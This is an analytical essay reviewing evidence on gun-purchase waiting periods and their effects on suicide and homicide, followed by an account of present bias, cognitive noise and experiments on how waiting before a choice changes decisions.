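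The main studies all use difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in a state's death rate after it adopts a waiting period and subtract the change over the same years in states whose laws stayed the same. If gun suicides fall by 8 percent in the states with a new waiting period and by 3 percent elsewhere, researchers attribute a drop of 5 percentage points to the law. This estimate is right only if death rates in both sets of states would have changed by the same amount without the new laws.

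In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. Waiting periods were associated with about 17 percent fewer gun homicides and 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides, depending on what else they controlled for. They then looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that required a background check and a five-day wait for handguns from licensed dealers between February 1994 and November 1998. It imposed new waits on 19 states, so local crime trends are less likely to have prompted them. Gun homicides again fell by about 17 percent, and gun suicides by about 6 percent.

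The Brady Act brought background checks and waits to many states at the same time, and Luca and colleagues could separate the two only because some states had one without the other. Their results also depend on how they sorted the states. Ludwig and Cook, in *Homicide and Suicide Rates*, had earlier compared states where dealers had to follow new procedures with states that already met the requirements. Luca and colleagues reclassified 16 states, some of which had waits before the Act or ran instant checks with no wait. They say this recoding is why they find an effect on homicide even in the years the earlier study covered.

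In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) used data from 1990 to 2013 to study whether states delayed gun purchases and for how long, including delays caused by licensing. They found that delays were associated with 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides and no significant rise in other suicides. They found no consistent effect on homicide, according to *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, a release from UAB, the university where several of them worked.

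The homicide result in Luca and colleagues held in every version of their analysis, but their suicide result did not hold when they allowed each state its own straight-line trend. Edwards and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Homicide also fell across the country from the early 1990s, for reasons that varied from place to place, and Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for factors such as policing tactics, drug use and lead exposure.

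A 17 percent fall in gun homicides is also a lot to expect from a few days' delay. It would mean that about one in six of the gun homicides that would otherwise have happened depended on a purchase that the wait delayed or prevented. A wait doesn't affect guns people already own, and the Brady wait did not cover private sales. The figure is easier to believe if waits stop some people from ever buying a gun, since each abandoned purchase could then prevent deaths for years.

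Arnold and Priestley (2025) used changes in the law and also compared counties by their distance from the nearest state without a wait (Healthcare Economist, *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, 2025). Waits reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by about 2 percent, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, according to a summary by the social science data archive ICPSR (*Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, 2026). The data covered 1991 to 2019, and they controlled for other state gun laws.

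The border result is some of the best evidence that the delay itself matters. A state that adopts a gun wait may also spend more on mental health care, which could reduce suicides even if the wait had no effect. But better care should help people near the state line about as much as people in the middle of the state. We would expect a weaker effect near the border if the wait works by keeping a gun out of reach for a few days. The two percentages are also consistent with each other. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so if nobody switched to another method, a 5 percent fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.5 percent.

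The largest and newest of the main estimates for suicide comes from *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), which found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or about 12 percent. The study used county death records from 1959 to 2019. It compared actual gun suicide rates in counties that adopted a wait with predictions of what those rates would have been without the wait, based on counties that had none.

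| Study | Comparison | Years | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | States before and after each change in the law | 1970–2014 | 7–11% fewer | About 17% fewer with guns |
| Edwards and colleagues | States by existence and length of delay | 1990–2013 | 2–5% fewer | No consistent effect |
| Arnold and Priestley, as summarised by ICPSR | Counties by law and distance from a state without a wait | 1991–2019 | About 5% fewer | Not studied |
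| Hadah and colleagues | Counties in states that adopted a wait or never had one | 1959–2019 | About 12% fewer | Not studied |

### Why the 12 percent is doubtful

Hadah and colleagues also estimated the effect for separate groups, and some of these estimates cannot be right. They report 14.4 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 white people. If white people made up 60 percent of the population, that fall alone would lower the overall rate by about 8.6 per 100,000. That is more than nine times the overall fall they found, and more than the total gun suicide rate of about 7.7 implied by their main result. The estimates could be consistent only if gun suicides among everyone else had risen enormously.

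The researchers estimate that gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell by 25 per 100,000, which they describe as 40 percent. That implies a starting rate of about 62. But in their analysis of the length of the wait, they give the average rate for the same age group as 25, so a fall of 25 would leave no gun suicides. The estimate is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.18, so chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 18 times in 100.

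The estimates for each extra day of waiting have a similar problem. For the whole population, one more day lowers gun suicides by a plausible 0.74 percent. For older people the estimate is 22.5 percent a day, which would add up to an impossible reduction of more than 100 percent over a five-day wait. The researchers advise caution about the exact sizes of the group effects and suggest that the predictions may rest on too few comparison states.

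Their results for suicides without a gun are even more troubling. After states adopted a wait, these suicides barely changed overall but fell among men, older people and white people. After states repealed a wait, they rose by 12.6 percent, while gun suicides rose by only 4.5 percent. A waiting period for guns has no direct effect on suicides by other methods. Hadah and colleagues suggest that a person who is waiting for a gun may get through the crisis and so not die by any method. This could explain a small change in other suicides, but hardly a percentage increase nearly three times that for gun suicides. More likely, something else was getting worse in the states that repealed their waits, and it could have raised gun suicides too.

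The estimates by age are also inconsistent. Older people supposedly benefited most when states adopted waiting periods, yet their gun suicides fell by 5.1 percent after repeal. Another study that Hadah and colleagues cite found that purchase delays mainly helped younger people. Estimates by race are no more reliable. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, a systematic review, found serious methodological concerns in both waiting-period studies it examined.

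Arnold and Priestley's 5 percent is a safer estimate than Hadah and colleagues' 12 percent, because states often pass gun laws in groups and only Arnold and Priestley controlled for the other laws. There is still some evidence for the 12 percent. Hadah and colleagues got similar results with several other statistical methods. They found no effect when they pretended that the laws had begun five years early, and no effect on deaths from causes other than suicide. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026), a news summary of a separate study in JAMA Network Open, reports that waiting periods were linked to 13 percent lower gun suicide rates.

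### Wisconsin's repeal

In June 2015 Wisconsin repealed a 48-hour wait for handguns. Oliphant, in *Effects of Wisconsin's handgun waiting period repeal on suicide rates*, compared the state with a weighted average of Minnesota, Iowa and Illinois that had followed a similar path before the repeal. Relative to that average, handgun suicides rose by about 30 percent, or 66 deaths a year, while suicides with any kind of gun rose by only 6.5 percent, or 26 deaths a year.

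If both figures are right, suicides recorded under other kinds of gun must have fallen by about 40 a year. After the repeal, some people may have used a handgun instead of another gun, which would change the type of gun but not the number of deaths. Differences in record-keeping may also contribute, because more than half of gun suicides in Minnesota, and three-quarters in Illinois, had no type of gun on record. The figure for all guns avoids both problems, but it is much less certain. When Oliphant tested seven other states as if each had repealed a wait, two showed an effect at least as large as Wisconsin's.

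Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, reanalysed the repeal because it is hard to match Wisconsin with a combination of other states. Its handgun suicide rate was already rising before 2015, and in 73 of the 161 months before the repeal it was higher than in any comparison state, so no average of those states could match it. Powell therefore built an artificial version of every state, using Wisconsin's data in some of them. Suppose Wisconsin helps to predict Iowa's rate before the repeal. If the repeal then raises Wisconsin's rate, the prediction for Iowa will be too high, and Powell can estimate the repeal's effect from the size of that error.

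With this method Powell also found a rise of about 30 percent in handgun suicides, with a p-value of 0.046. That figure is an average of estimates that vary widely. The comparison based on Iowa, which carries the most weight, implies a rise of about 11 percent, and the one based on Wisconsin itself implies about 66 percent. More than half of the weight also goes to Indiana and Mississippi, which are missing from Powell's own list of comparison states. That may be a labelling slip for Illinois and Minnesota, which are on the list. Powell looked only at handguns, so the reanalysis does not settle whether more people died. But it does make it less likely that the rise in handgun suicides merely continued an old trend.

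Independent reviewers at RAND, an American research organisation, have reached a similarly modest view of the whole field. The fifth edition of their review of gun laws, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies (RAND, 2026). They found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce overall suicides and gun homicides, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). The review covers work published up to the end of 2024, so it does not include the later papers by Arnold and Priestley and by Hadah and colleagues.

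"Moderate" is also weaker than it sounds. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* explains that the ratings compare gun policies with each other and don't express absolute confidence, because research on gun laws is thin compared with research on, say, smoking and cancer. The rating is also higher for all homicides than for gun homicides, which is odd because a waiting period for guns should reduce total homicides mainly by reducing gun homicides.

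### What happens during the wait

Waiting periods for gun purchases probably prevent a small share of gun suicides, perhaps 2 to 5 percent. There are several possible explanations, some of which Luca and colleagues describe. The buyer may calm down. The opportunity to use the gun may pass, even if the buyer is just as angry. Some people with a bad but temporary reason for wanting a gun may never buy one. Family, friends or a doctor may also step in before the buyer collects it.

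Anger brief enough to fade during a gun waiting period does lead to violence. Luca and colleagues cite a study by Card and Dahl, which found that domestic violence rises by about 10 percent after the local American football team loses a game it was expected to win. Few people are still furious about a football game three days later. The study is evidence that hot states cause violence, but a waiting period could matter only if someone this angry went out to buy a gun.

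For suicide, the idea of a passing crisis has more support. Hadah and colleagues point to research linking suicide to sudden shocks, such as losing a job, and to brief periods of distress. The crisis can pass even if its cause remains. According to Robinson, one of the researchers quoted by UAB, only about one in ten people who survive a suicide attempt later die by suicide, so a wait that prevents a suicide usually does more than delay it.

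The crisis explanation fits the border result, since someone who can get a gun elsewhere within an hour or two doesn't have to wait. It also implies that a gun wait should do little for a person who already has a gun at home. This is another reason to doubt the huge effects that Hadah and colleagues report for white Americans, who are more likely than others to own a gun. The researchers noticed this problem and suggested that a wait might still matter for someone buying an additional gun in a crisis.

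Waits also reduce gun sales. In late 2012 demand for guns surged across the United States and stayed high for about six months. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, found that handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchases, and that these states had 3 percent lower homicide rates over the same period. A few days' delay should hardly matter to a buyer who expects to own a gun for decades, and Koenig and Schindler concluded that entirely rational buyers would not respond to it this way. We can't tell from the lost sales whether people cooled off, wanted the gun only if they could have it at once, or decided that a second trip to the shop was too much bother.

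None of these researchers measured whether other people stepped in. A relative can step in only if she learns about the purchase, which suggests that a wait would help people who live with others more than people who live alone. None of the researchers broke down the death records by whether the person lived alone.

Better data could separate the explanations. If waits mainly keep guns away from people in a crisis, they should prevent deaths in the days after a purchase and make little difference a year later. If they mainly deter buyers, fewer people would own guns and the benefit would build over years. A state's annual death count combines both effects. Oliphant calls for research on individual buyers. Records linking each purchase to any later death would show how soon after buying a gun people are at risk.

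American courts have so far decided these cases mainly on constitutional text and history. In August 2025, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled 2–1 that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violates the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In 2026, Judge Aframe wrote the opinion for the appeals court that covers Maine, which sided with the state on its 72-hour wait. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

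## Present bias: why it matters where in the decision the delay falls

Some of the people who did not buy a handgun in states that delayed sales may have been calm. Present bias may have made them want a gun only if they could take it home that day. Unlike anger, present bias does not fade during a wait, because people who have waited a week still favor whatever is immediate when the week ends. A delay can weaken its effect only by falling between the choice and its consequences, so where the delay falls can matter more than how long it lasts.

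### The β-δ model

Economists usually describe present bias with two numbers. The number δ (delta) stands for ordinary discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every period it is late. If δ is 0.99 a week, a reward of 100 is worth 99 when it comes in a week and about 98 when it comes in two. The number β (beta) applies once to everything that does not happen now, however soon it comes. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, credits this factor to Laibson (1997) and gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

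value now = u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad today's consequences are for the person, u₁ is the same for the next period, and so on. A β below 1 means present bias. Someone with a β of 1 has none and sticks to her plans unless something changes. A few people have a β above 1 and give extra weight to the future.

When both consequences lie in the future, β shrinks them equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person choosing in February between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours two weeks later would choose the seven hours whatever their β, if we ignore ordinary discounting. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full but the eight hours count as only 8 × β, so the person would put the work off if their β were below 0.875. With a β of 0.9, they would still do it on 1 April.

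People also differ in how well they know their own β. A sophisticated person predicts it correctly. A naive person believes it will be 1 from tomorrow onwards, so she expects to be patient later even though she is impatient today. Many people are probably somewhere in between. Sophisticated people sometimes limit their own future options, for example by setting themselves strict deadlines or putting savings out of easy reach (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*).

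### One choice, with the delay in different places

Suppose a person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 can have either 100 immediately or 130 a week later. The table shows what she chooses when the law imposes no delay, when it delays both rewards by a week, and when it makes her wait a week before choosing.

| When she chooses | When the rewards come | Value of the 100 | Value of the 130 | She takes |
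|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today, or in a week | 100 | 0.7 × 130 = 91 | 100 |
| Today, and she cannot change her mind | In a week, or in two weeks | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 130 = 91 | 130 |
| In a week, having known the options all along | That same day, or a week later | 100 | 0.7 × 130 = 91 | 100 |

Delaying both rewards changes her choice because β now shrinks the smaller reward too. Making her wait before choosing changes nothing, since the 100 is immediate again by the time she chooses. If asked during the wait, she would favour the 130, because both rewards are still in the future and she is comparing 70 with 91. A naive person would believe this answer, while a sophisticated person would know that she was going to take the 100 but could not prevent it without a way to commit herself in advance. Imas and colleagues' online workers did choose differently after an hour's wait, so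 something other than present bias must have changed in that hour.

Even a delay in the right place affects only some choices. Someone with a β of 0.7 prefers an immediate 100 to any later reward below about 143, so the delay can change her choice only when the later reward is between 100 and about 143. She would wait for 150 without a delay, and she would take the 100 over a later 90 under every design.

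The middle row of the table also holds only if she cannot reopen the choice. If she could, she would take the 100 as soon as it became available. Most laws that delay delivery do not bind people to a decision in this way, but they have a similar effect on purchases because the buyer can never have the goods immediately. Suppose she is considering a purchase on credit that will bring her 100 of enjoyment when it arrives and 130 of repayments later. If the shop delivers immediately, the purchase is worth 100 − 91 = 9 to her, and she buys. If the law delays delivery by a week and the repayments still come after that, the purchase is worth 70 − 91 = −21, and she doesn't. If she comes back tomorrow, the goods will still be a week away, so she will again decide not to buy.

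Delaying delivery but not payment can also deter people from good purchases. If she must pay 80 today for something that will be worth 100 when it arrives next week, she discounts the benefit to 70 and turns it down. If she pays on delivery, she discounts the payment too, to 56, and orders it. A delivery delay meant to correct present bias should therefore delay payment as well.

### Why people put off cancelling

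A right to cancel doesn't delay the buyer's getting the goods, so it can only work through what she does afterwards. Suppose she regrets buying a coat. Returning it takes effort equivalent to a loss of 20 on the day, and the refund, worth 25, comes later. Without present bias, she would return the coat because the refund is worth more than the effort.

With a β of 0.7, the refund is worth 17.5 to her today, less than the 20 of effort. But when she thinks about sending the coat back tomorrow, both the effort and the refund are in the future, so she discounts both and compares 14 with 17.5. A naive buyer therefore decides to do it tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. On the last day she can no longer put it off, but 20 is still more than 17.5, so she lets the right lapse and keeps the coat.

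A sophisticated buyer with the same β would not return the coat either, because every day the effort outweighs the refund. But she knows this in the shop, so she treats the sale as final and may not buy the coat at all. The naive buyer values the right to cancel at 0.7 × (25 − 20) = 3.5 when she buys, but never gets that value. In this example, the right makes her slightly more likely to buy and does not help her afterwards.

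Giving her 30 days instead of 14 would only postpone the same failure by 16 days. Reducing the effort would help. If the effort of returning the coat were 17 instead of 20, the return would be worth it to her on the last day, when she would compare 17 with 17.5. She would still wait until then, because effort tomorrow always seems smaller to her than effort today, and she could lose the refund if she caught a cold or forgot the deadline. The European rule that websites must offer a clear way to withdraw from a purchase reduces part of this effort, although someone still has to take the coat to the post office.

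### How strong is present bias?

These examples depend on β being 0.7. At 0.9, the person would value the later reward at 117 and wait for it without any help. She would also value the refund at 22.5 and return the coat before the deadline. So whether lawmakers need to worry about present bias depends on the actual size of β.

Present bias seems to depend on what people are choosing. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had participants divide tedious work between two dates and ran a similar experiment with money. For work, they estimated a β of 0.89, according to Cerrone and colleagues. For money, it was 0.99, which they could not distinguish from no present bias. This makes sense, because someone who receives 20 dollars today need not spend it today, whereas an hour of dull typing is unpleasant while she does it.

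Some experiments may also have missed present bias over money because they paid too slowly. *How Soon is Now?* reports a laboratory experiment in Kenya with 494 participants, which sent some same-day payments to people's phones immediately and others at the close of the business day. It found present bias, with a β of 0.902 to 0.924, only when the money arrived immediately after the session, so a delay of a few hours was apparently enough to remove the effect.

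Work takes slightly longer to lose its immediacy. Reddinger cites a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which present bias over similar tasks weakened quickly within three days, mostly in the first two. If this also holds for purchases, a three-day delivery delay might counter present bias nearly as well as a three-week one, whereas serious anger or grief could need much longer. A lawmaker concerned only with present bias would then have little reason to prefer New Mexico's seven-day gun wait to Maine's 72 hours.

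Reviews of the literature agree that present bias exists and that its strength depends on the type of reward. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide a budget between dates. They found present bias on average, large differences between studies, and a modest tendency for researchers to report results that showed more of it. A larger review of 86 studies by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, put β at 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for other rewards. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, and strongest for things people consume. This matters for waiting periods because many of them concern something a person wants to have or be rid of, not a payment.

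The newest estimates of β for work are lower than the older ones. Cerrone and colleagues asked people online to choose how many typing tasks to do on each of three consecutive days. All payments came on the third day, which separated impatience about work from impatience about money. Participants chose about 14 percent fewer tasks when they had to do them the same day, which implies a β of 0.70 to 0.79. For money, the study found no significant present bias on average, though individuals varied a good deal in both directions.

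The experiment's sample was small, and excluding some participants may have exaggerated the result. The researchers based their main estimates on 80 people, after dropping the 21 whose choices most often broke certain consistency rules. One rule was that people should choose at least as much work for a later day as for today. Someone who often breaks it has a β above 1, so leaving such people out would tend to lower the average β.

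Cerrone and colleagues also asked participants to predict their own later choices. Their predictions implied a β of 0.80 to 0.88, so they foresaw some but not all of their present bias, although the gap between predicted and actual β was not statistically significant. In earlier experiments by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk, participants expected almost no present bias in themselves, but they had to predict a week ahead instead of a day, which is presumably harder. Fedyk's participants did expect present bias in other people, whose β they put at 0.87. If voters think the same way, they may support waiting periods for everyone else while seeing no need for one themselves.

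### When a choice is certain to count

In most of these experiments, unlike in real decisions, participants make many choices and the researcher carries out one of them at random, so each choice probably won't count. Reddinger suspected that this uncertainty weakens present bias. In an older study that he describes, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) asked people to imagine choosing between $50 now and $55 in four weeks, and 82 percent preferred the $50. When either prize had only a 50 percent chance of being paid, 39 percent did. Keeping both prizes certain but moving them 26 weeks into the future lowered the share about as much, to 37 percent.

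To test this with real work, Reddinger gave online workers 360 small counting tasks to divide between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before starting. For one group, each of ten choices had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect, and their β was 0.895, close to the usual estimates. Another group knew on the first Wednesday that the choice they were making would take effect, and their β was 0.281.

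Taken literally, a β of 0.281 means that people care more than three times as much about today as about any later day. If it is right, the standard experiments greatly understate present bias in ordinary life, where a choice such as signing a contract is certain to take effect. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from below zero to about 0.65. A third group knew which exchange rate between the two Wednesdays would apply, but a coin toss still decided whether their Monday or their Wednesday choice would count. Their β was 0.336, almost as low. If certainty were the main cause, the coin toss should have made more difference.

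At the exchange rate that produced the low estimates, putting all the work off until the second Wednesday also reduced it from 360 tasks to 288. Reddinger describes postponement as requiring 25 percent more work, but the formula and screenshots in the same paper show that it required 20 percent less. The workers clearly did less on the first Wednesday than they had planned on the Monday, but the experiment does not show that they would have accepted much extra work in exchange for postponing.

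The last column of the table below shows how large a later reward would have to be, under each estimate, for a person to prefer it to 100 now, ignoring ordinary discounting.

| Source | What people chose | β | 100 now beats any later reward below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | 0.99 | 101 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Work | 0.89 | 112 |
| *How Soon is Now?* | Money sent immediately | 0.902–0.924 | 108–111 |
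| Cheung and colleagues | Money, 86-study review | 0.938 | 107 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Other rewards, same review | 0.750 | 133 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | Work | 0.70–0.79 | 127–143 |
| Reddinger | Work, one-in-ten chance of counting | 0.895 | 112 |
| Reddinger | Work, certain to count | 0.281 | 356 |

For money, present bias changes only close decisions. For food, rest or relief from an unpleasant task, it can lead people to pass up a later benefit that is a quarter or a third larger. These figures are averages, and the typical person may be less biased than they suggest. When Cerrone and colleagues estimated β separately for each participant, the median for work was 0.91.

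### Mistakes that look like impatience

Choices that look impatient may also come from the difficulty of comparing amounts at different dates. To compare $40 today with $50 in a year, a person has to work out what a year's delay is worth to her, which is hard. If people settle on a rough answer, they will treat delays of one month and one year too much alike. They will then seem very impatient about the month and surprisingly patient about the year, even if they have no special attachment to the present. Economists call this explanation cognitive noise.

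Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, describe the process with a formula much like the one for projection bias:

stated value = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

The default is the answer a person would give without thinking, and λ (lambda) is higher the more clearly she has worked out the true value. Suppose $100 loses 4 percent of its value to her with each month of delay, her default is $50 and λ is 0.8. She should value $100 in one month at $96 but says about $87, as if it lost 13 percent of its value in a month. She should value $100 in seven years at about $3 but says nearly $13. The same error makes her too impatient about the near future and too patient about the distant future.

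*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests this by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. Participants valued, for example, $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent each time, with the money paid immediately. The correct answer is about $31, and any other answer loses money. Since nobody had to wait, impatience could not affect the answers.

People still made the errors usually taken for impatience, undervaluing payments that shrank only a few times and overvaluing those that shrank many times. Fitting the β-δ model to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which would count as strong evidence of present bias in an ordinary study. Apparent yearly impatience fell as the number of times a payment shrank grew, and this fall was 86 percent as large as in the same kind of task with real delays.

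The same 500 people did both kinds of task, and those who gave low values in one tended to give low values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. This suggests that similar errors affect both. The correlation could partly reflect carelessness, since someone who clicks through a survey without reading will do badly on every page, but a separate experiment provides further evidence. In it, people said how sure they were that a choice reflected what the delayed payment was worth to them. Among those with any doubt, the yearly impatience implied by their choices was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years. Among those with no doubt, it was only twice as high. Writing the amounts or dates as algebra problems and adding a 25-second time limit made people less certain and strengthened the pattern.

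Enke and colleagues explained away only part of present bias. They compared choices between a payment now and one several months later with choices in which both payments were several months further off. Moving both payments into the future lowered people's implied yearly impatience by about 4 percentage points, while the equivalent change in the shrinking task had the opposite effect. Neither doubt nor the algebra strengthened the effect in the real-delay tasks. People therefore do seem to have a genuine preference for the present, but it is smaller than the usual estimates for money imply.

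Estimates of β that rely on how people value money over delays of different lengths are the most exposed to cognitive noise. Experiments on work often ask people to divide the same tasks between the same two dates, once in advance and once on the first date. The gap between the dates is the same both times, so a tendency to treat all delays alike should not make people postpone more when the first date arrives. Cerrone and colleagues, citing Strack and Taubinsky (2026), discuss a different weakness of these experiments. A worker who puts off more tasks on Wednesday than she had planned on Monday may have done so because she learned in the meantime that Wednesday would be busy.

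Enke and Graeber conclude that both explanations are needed. In their data on money and food vouchers, allowing for people's doubts improved the model's fit twice as much as allowing for present bias did, but the model still had to include some present bias to match the choices. The balance between the two could be quite different for work and consumption, since most of the evidence for cognitive noise comes from payments.

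### What each explanation predicts for waiting periods

The two explanations make nearly opposite predictions about the choice between 100 now and 130 in a week. Suppose a person has no present bias but finds the later reward hard to value. Her default is half the amount, or 65, and her λ is 0.5. She values the 130 at 97.5 and takes the 100, as a present-biased person would.

A wait before delivery doesn't help her. If both rewards move a week into the future, they are still a week apart and the gap is just as hard to judge, so she still prefers the 100. A wait before choosing could help if she uses it to think. If thinking raises her λ to 0.8, she values the 130 at 117 and waits for it. Someone with a β of 0.7 who sees the sums perfectly is helped only by a wait before delivery.

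If the problem is cognitive noise, she may not need a wait at all, because a calculator or a good adviser might raise her λ within minutes. Enke and Graeber unexpectedly told some participants that a poll of economists recommended the most patient choice available. People who had doubts about their decision were twice as likely as others to revise it in that direction. Unsure people might follow advice to be less patient just as readily, so this is weaker support than it seems, but it does suggest that many of them were not attached to their first answer. A sophisticated present-biased person would have less use for such advice, because she already knows she will regret taking the 100.

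More thought will not always make people more patient. Someone who overvalues rewards many years away should become less willing to wait for them after calculating what they are worth today. A reflection period could therefore fail to encourage long-term saving even if people use the time well.

A consumer loan could involve both problems, because the borrower gets cash today and the repayments are hard to add up. Paying out the money three days after she signs would reduce how tempting the cash is. A plain statement of the total cost would help with the arithmetic, and she could read it before signing without a waiting period. A three-day wait before signing, with the cash available immediately afterward, would help only if she used some of that time to work out the loan's total cost.

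## Time to think and time to learn

A borrower who has to wait three days before signing may use the time to add up what the loan will cost, ask her brother about the lender, or not think about it at all. The law sets only the length of the wait. There is fairly good experimental evidence that people who know their options use a wait to think, at least when it lasts an hour or a day. Researchers know much less about what people learn from others or from events during a wait.

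### What an hour's wait did to a work plan

The best evidence on thinking comes from the online workers who divided tasks between two one-hour periods. Imas and colleagues paid 122 of them $20 each to count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, which took about a minute a table. Each worker could do 40 tables in the first period or postpone some or all of them to the second. In three of the choices, a worker who postponed all 40 would have to do 60, 50 or 45 tables later, and in a fourth the number stayed at 40. Everyone had to stay for the full time, so working early did not end the session sooner.

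Workers who chose as soon as they had read the terms assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first period. Those who read the terms and then waited an hour assigned 35.4, or 17 percent more, although the β-δ model predicts no difference.

Waiting an hour does not by itself seem to make people more willing to work. The group that waited without seeing the terms assigned 1.3 fewer tables to the first period than the workers who chose at once, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

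The wait might instead have worked because the workers settled on a plan at the start of the hour, while all the work was still in the future, and then stuck to it. To test this, another group had to choose immediately for two work periods that began an hour later. According to the paper's text, this had 40 percent of the effect of waiting, but the averages in its main table imply only about a quarter (1.25 extra early tables, compared with 5.05). The share of choices with all the work in the first period rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 27 after a wait. Each group had only about 30 people, so these figures are imprecise, but committing in advance clearly did less than waiting.

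The laboratory repeat involved 72 people, who could read or watch videos during the hour but not use their phones. Waiting raised early work by 14 percent, from 29.6 tables to 33.8. Straight after choosing, everyone answered some trick questions. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. On the three best-known questions, people who had waited got 2.00 right on average and the others got 1.97. The hour had helped people with the choice they knew about but hadn't made them more careful in general. A buyer can't think about terms she hasn't seen, so any part of a waiting period that passes before she sees them would be wasted.

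It is less certain that the waiting group chose better rather than just developing a preference for finishing early. Many workers already had that preference, as 45 percent chose to do 40 tables early over 35 later. If waiting strengthened it, more people should have chosen the 40 after waiting. Waiting seems instead to have lowered the share by 13 percentage points online and 10 in the laboratory, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even when postponing work did not add to it, people who had waited did about three more tables early, though this difference was not significant either.

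### Flour coupons in Bukavu

Imas and colleagues also ran a study at a small grocery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. The coupon was worth one bag at first and gained a bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some customers could redeem it on the spot, while for others the whole schedule started a day later. In the first group, 25 percent redeemed the coupon on the earliest possible date, for a single bag, compared with 9 percent in the second group.

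The researchers admit that other factors could explain the difference. Customers who could redeem the coupon at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back. Customers who doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later also had a reason to take one bag immediately. These factors probably don't account for the whole effect. Most customers came in every day, and missed visits alone would explain the drop only if nearly two-thirds of the people who wanted the single bag had stayed away. Adjusting for distance from the shop and for how much customers trusted other people barely changed the result.

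However, the wait does not seem to have made people more patient overall or brought them more flour. Among customers who let the earliest date pass, those with the delayed schedule redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner than the others. Combined with the 25 and 9 percent, this implies that the delayed group collected no more flour on average, and probably slightly less, perhaps because customers who turned down the single bag on the first day then also had a night to think.

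All these choices cover short periods. The work options were an hour apart, and the flour options were at most four days apart. Someone deciding on an operation or a divorce has to imagine their life years ahead. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait has to be, whether it works better if people are told to think, and whether it stops working on people who face it repeatedly.

### Why thinking would change the choice

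Imas and colleagues suggest that people use the wait to picture what each option will be like. They borrow a model from Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in which a person knows how today's work will feel but has only a blurred idea of tomorrow's. Because she doesn't trust the blurred idea, she gives it less weight:

weight on a later consequence = 1 / (1 + noise / spread)

The noise is the variance of the errors in a worker's forecast, and the spread is the variance of actual outcomes. If the two are equal, the weight is 0.5. A worker choosing between 40 tables now and 60 later then treats the 60 as if they were 30, so she puts the work off. If an hour's thought cuts the noise to a quarter of the spread, the weight rises to 0.8, the 60 tables count as 48, and she does the 40 now. If the work grew only to 45 tables, those would count as 36 and she would still put it off, so closer choices need more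 thought.

This weight has the same role as λ in the formula for cognitive noise, but unlike β, it can rise while a person waits. The online data fit a mixture of the two. Imas and colleagues estimate a β of 0.91 and find that having no time to think lowered the weight on later work by another 16 percent.

Nobody observed how the workers reached their decisions, though. A worker who noticed while cooking that 60 is more than 40 would have made the same choice as one who imagined her second hour of counting. A clearer price list would have helped the first worker as much as the wait did, but someone who cannot imagine recovering from an operation may need the time.

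The result may also apply to services that remove a wait. American taxpayers usually get their refunds about three weeks after filing, and a tax preparer working with Walmart offered to lend them the money at once on a gift card, free of charge. Imas and colleagues argue, though they did not test it, that if people use the three weeks to decide how much to save, getting the money immediately could lead them to spend more of it.

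### When waiting makes people want something more

Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, explain the effect of waiting differently. They think people who have waited for something conclude that it must be worth having. If both options come to seem more valuable, the gap between them also seems bigger, and the better one becomes worth waiting longer for.

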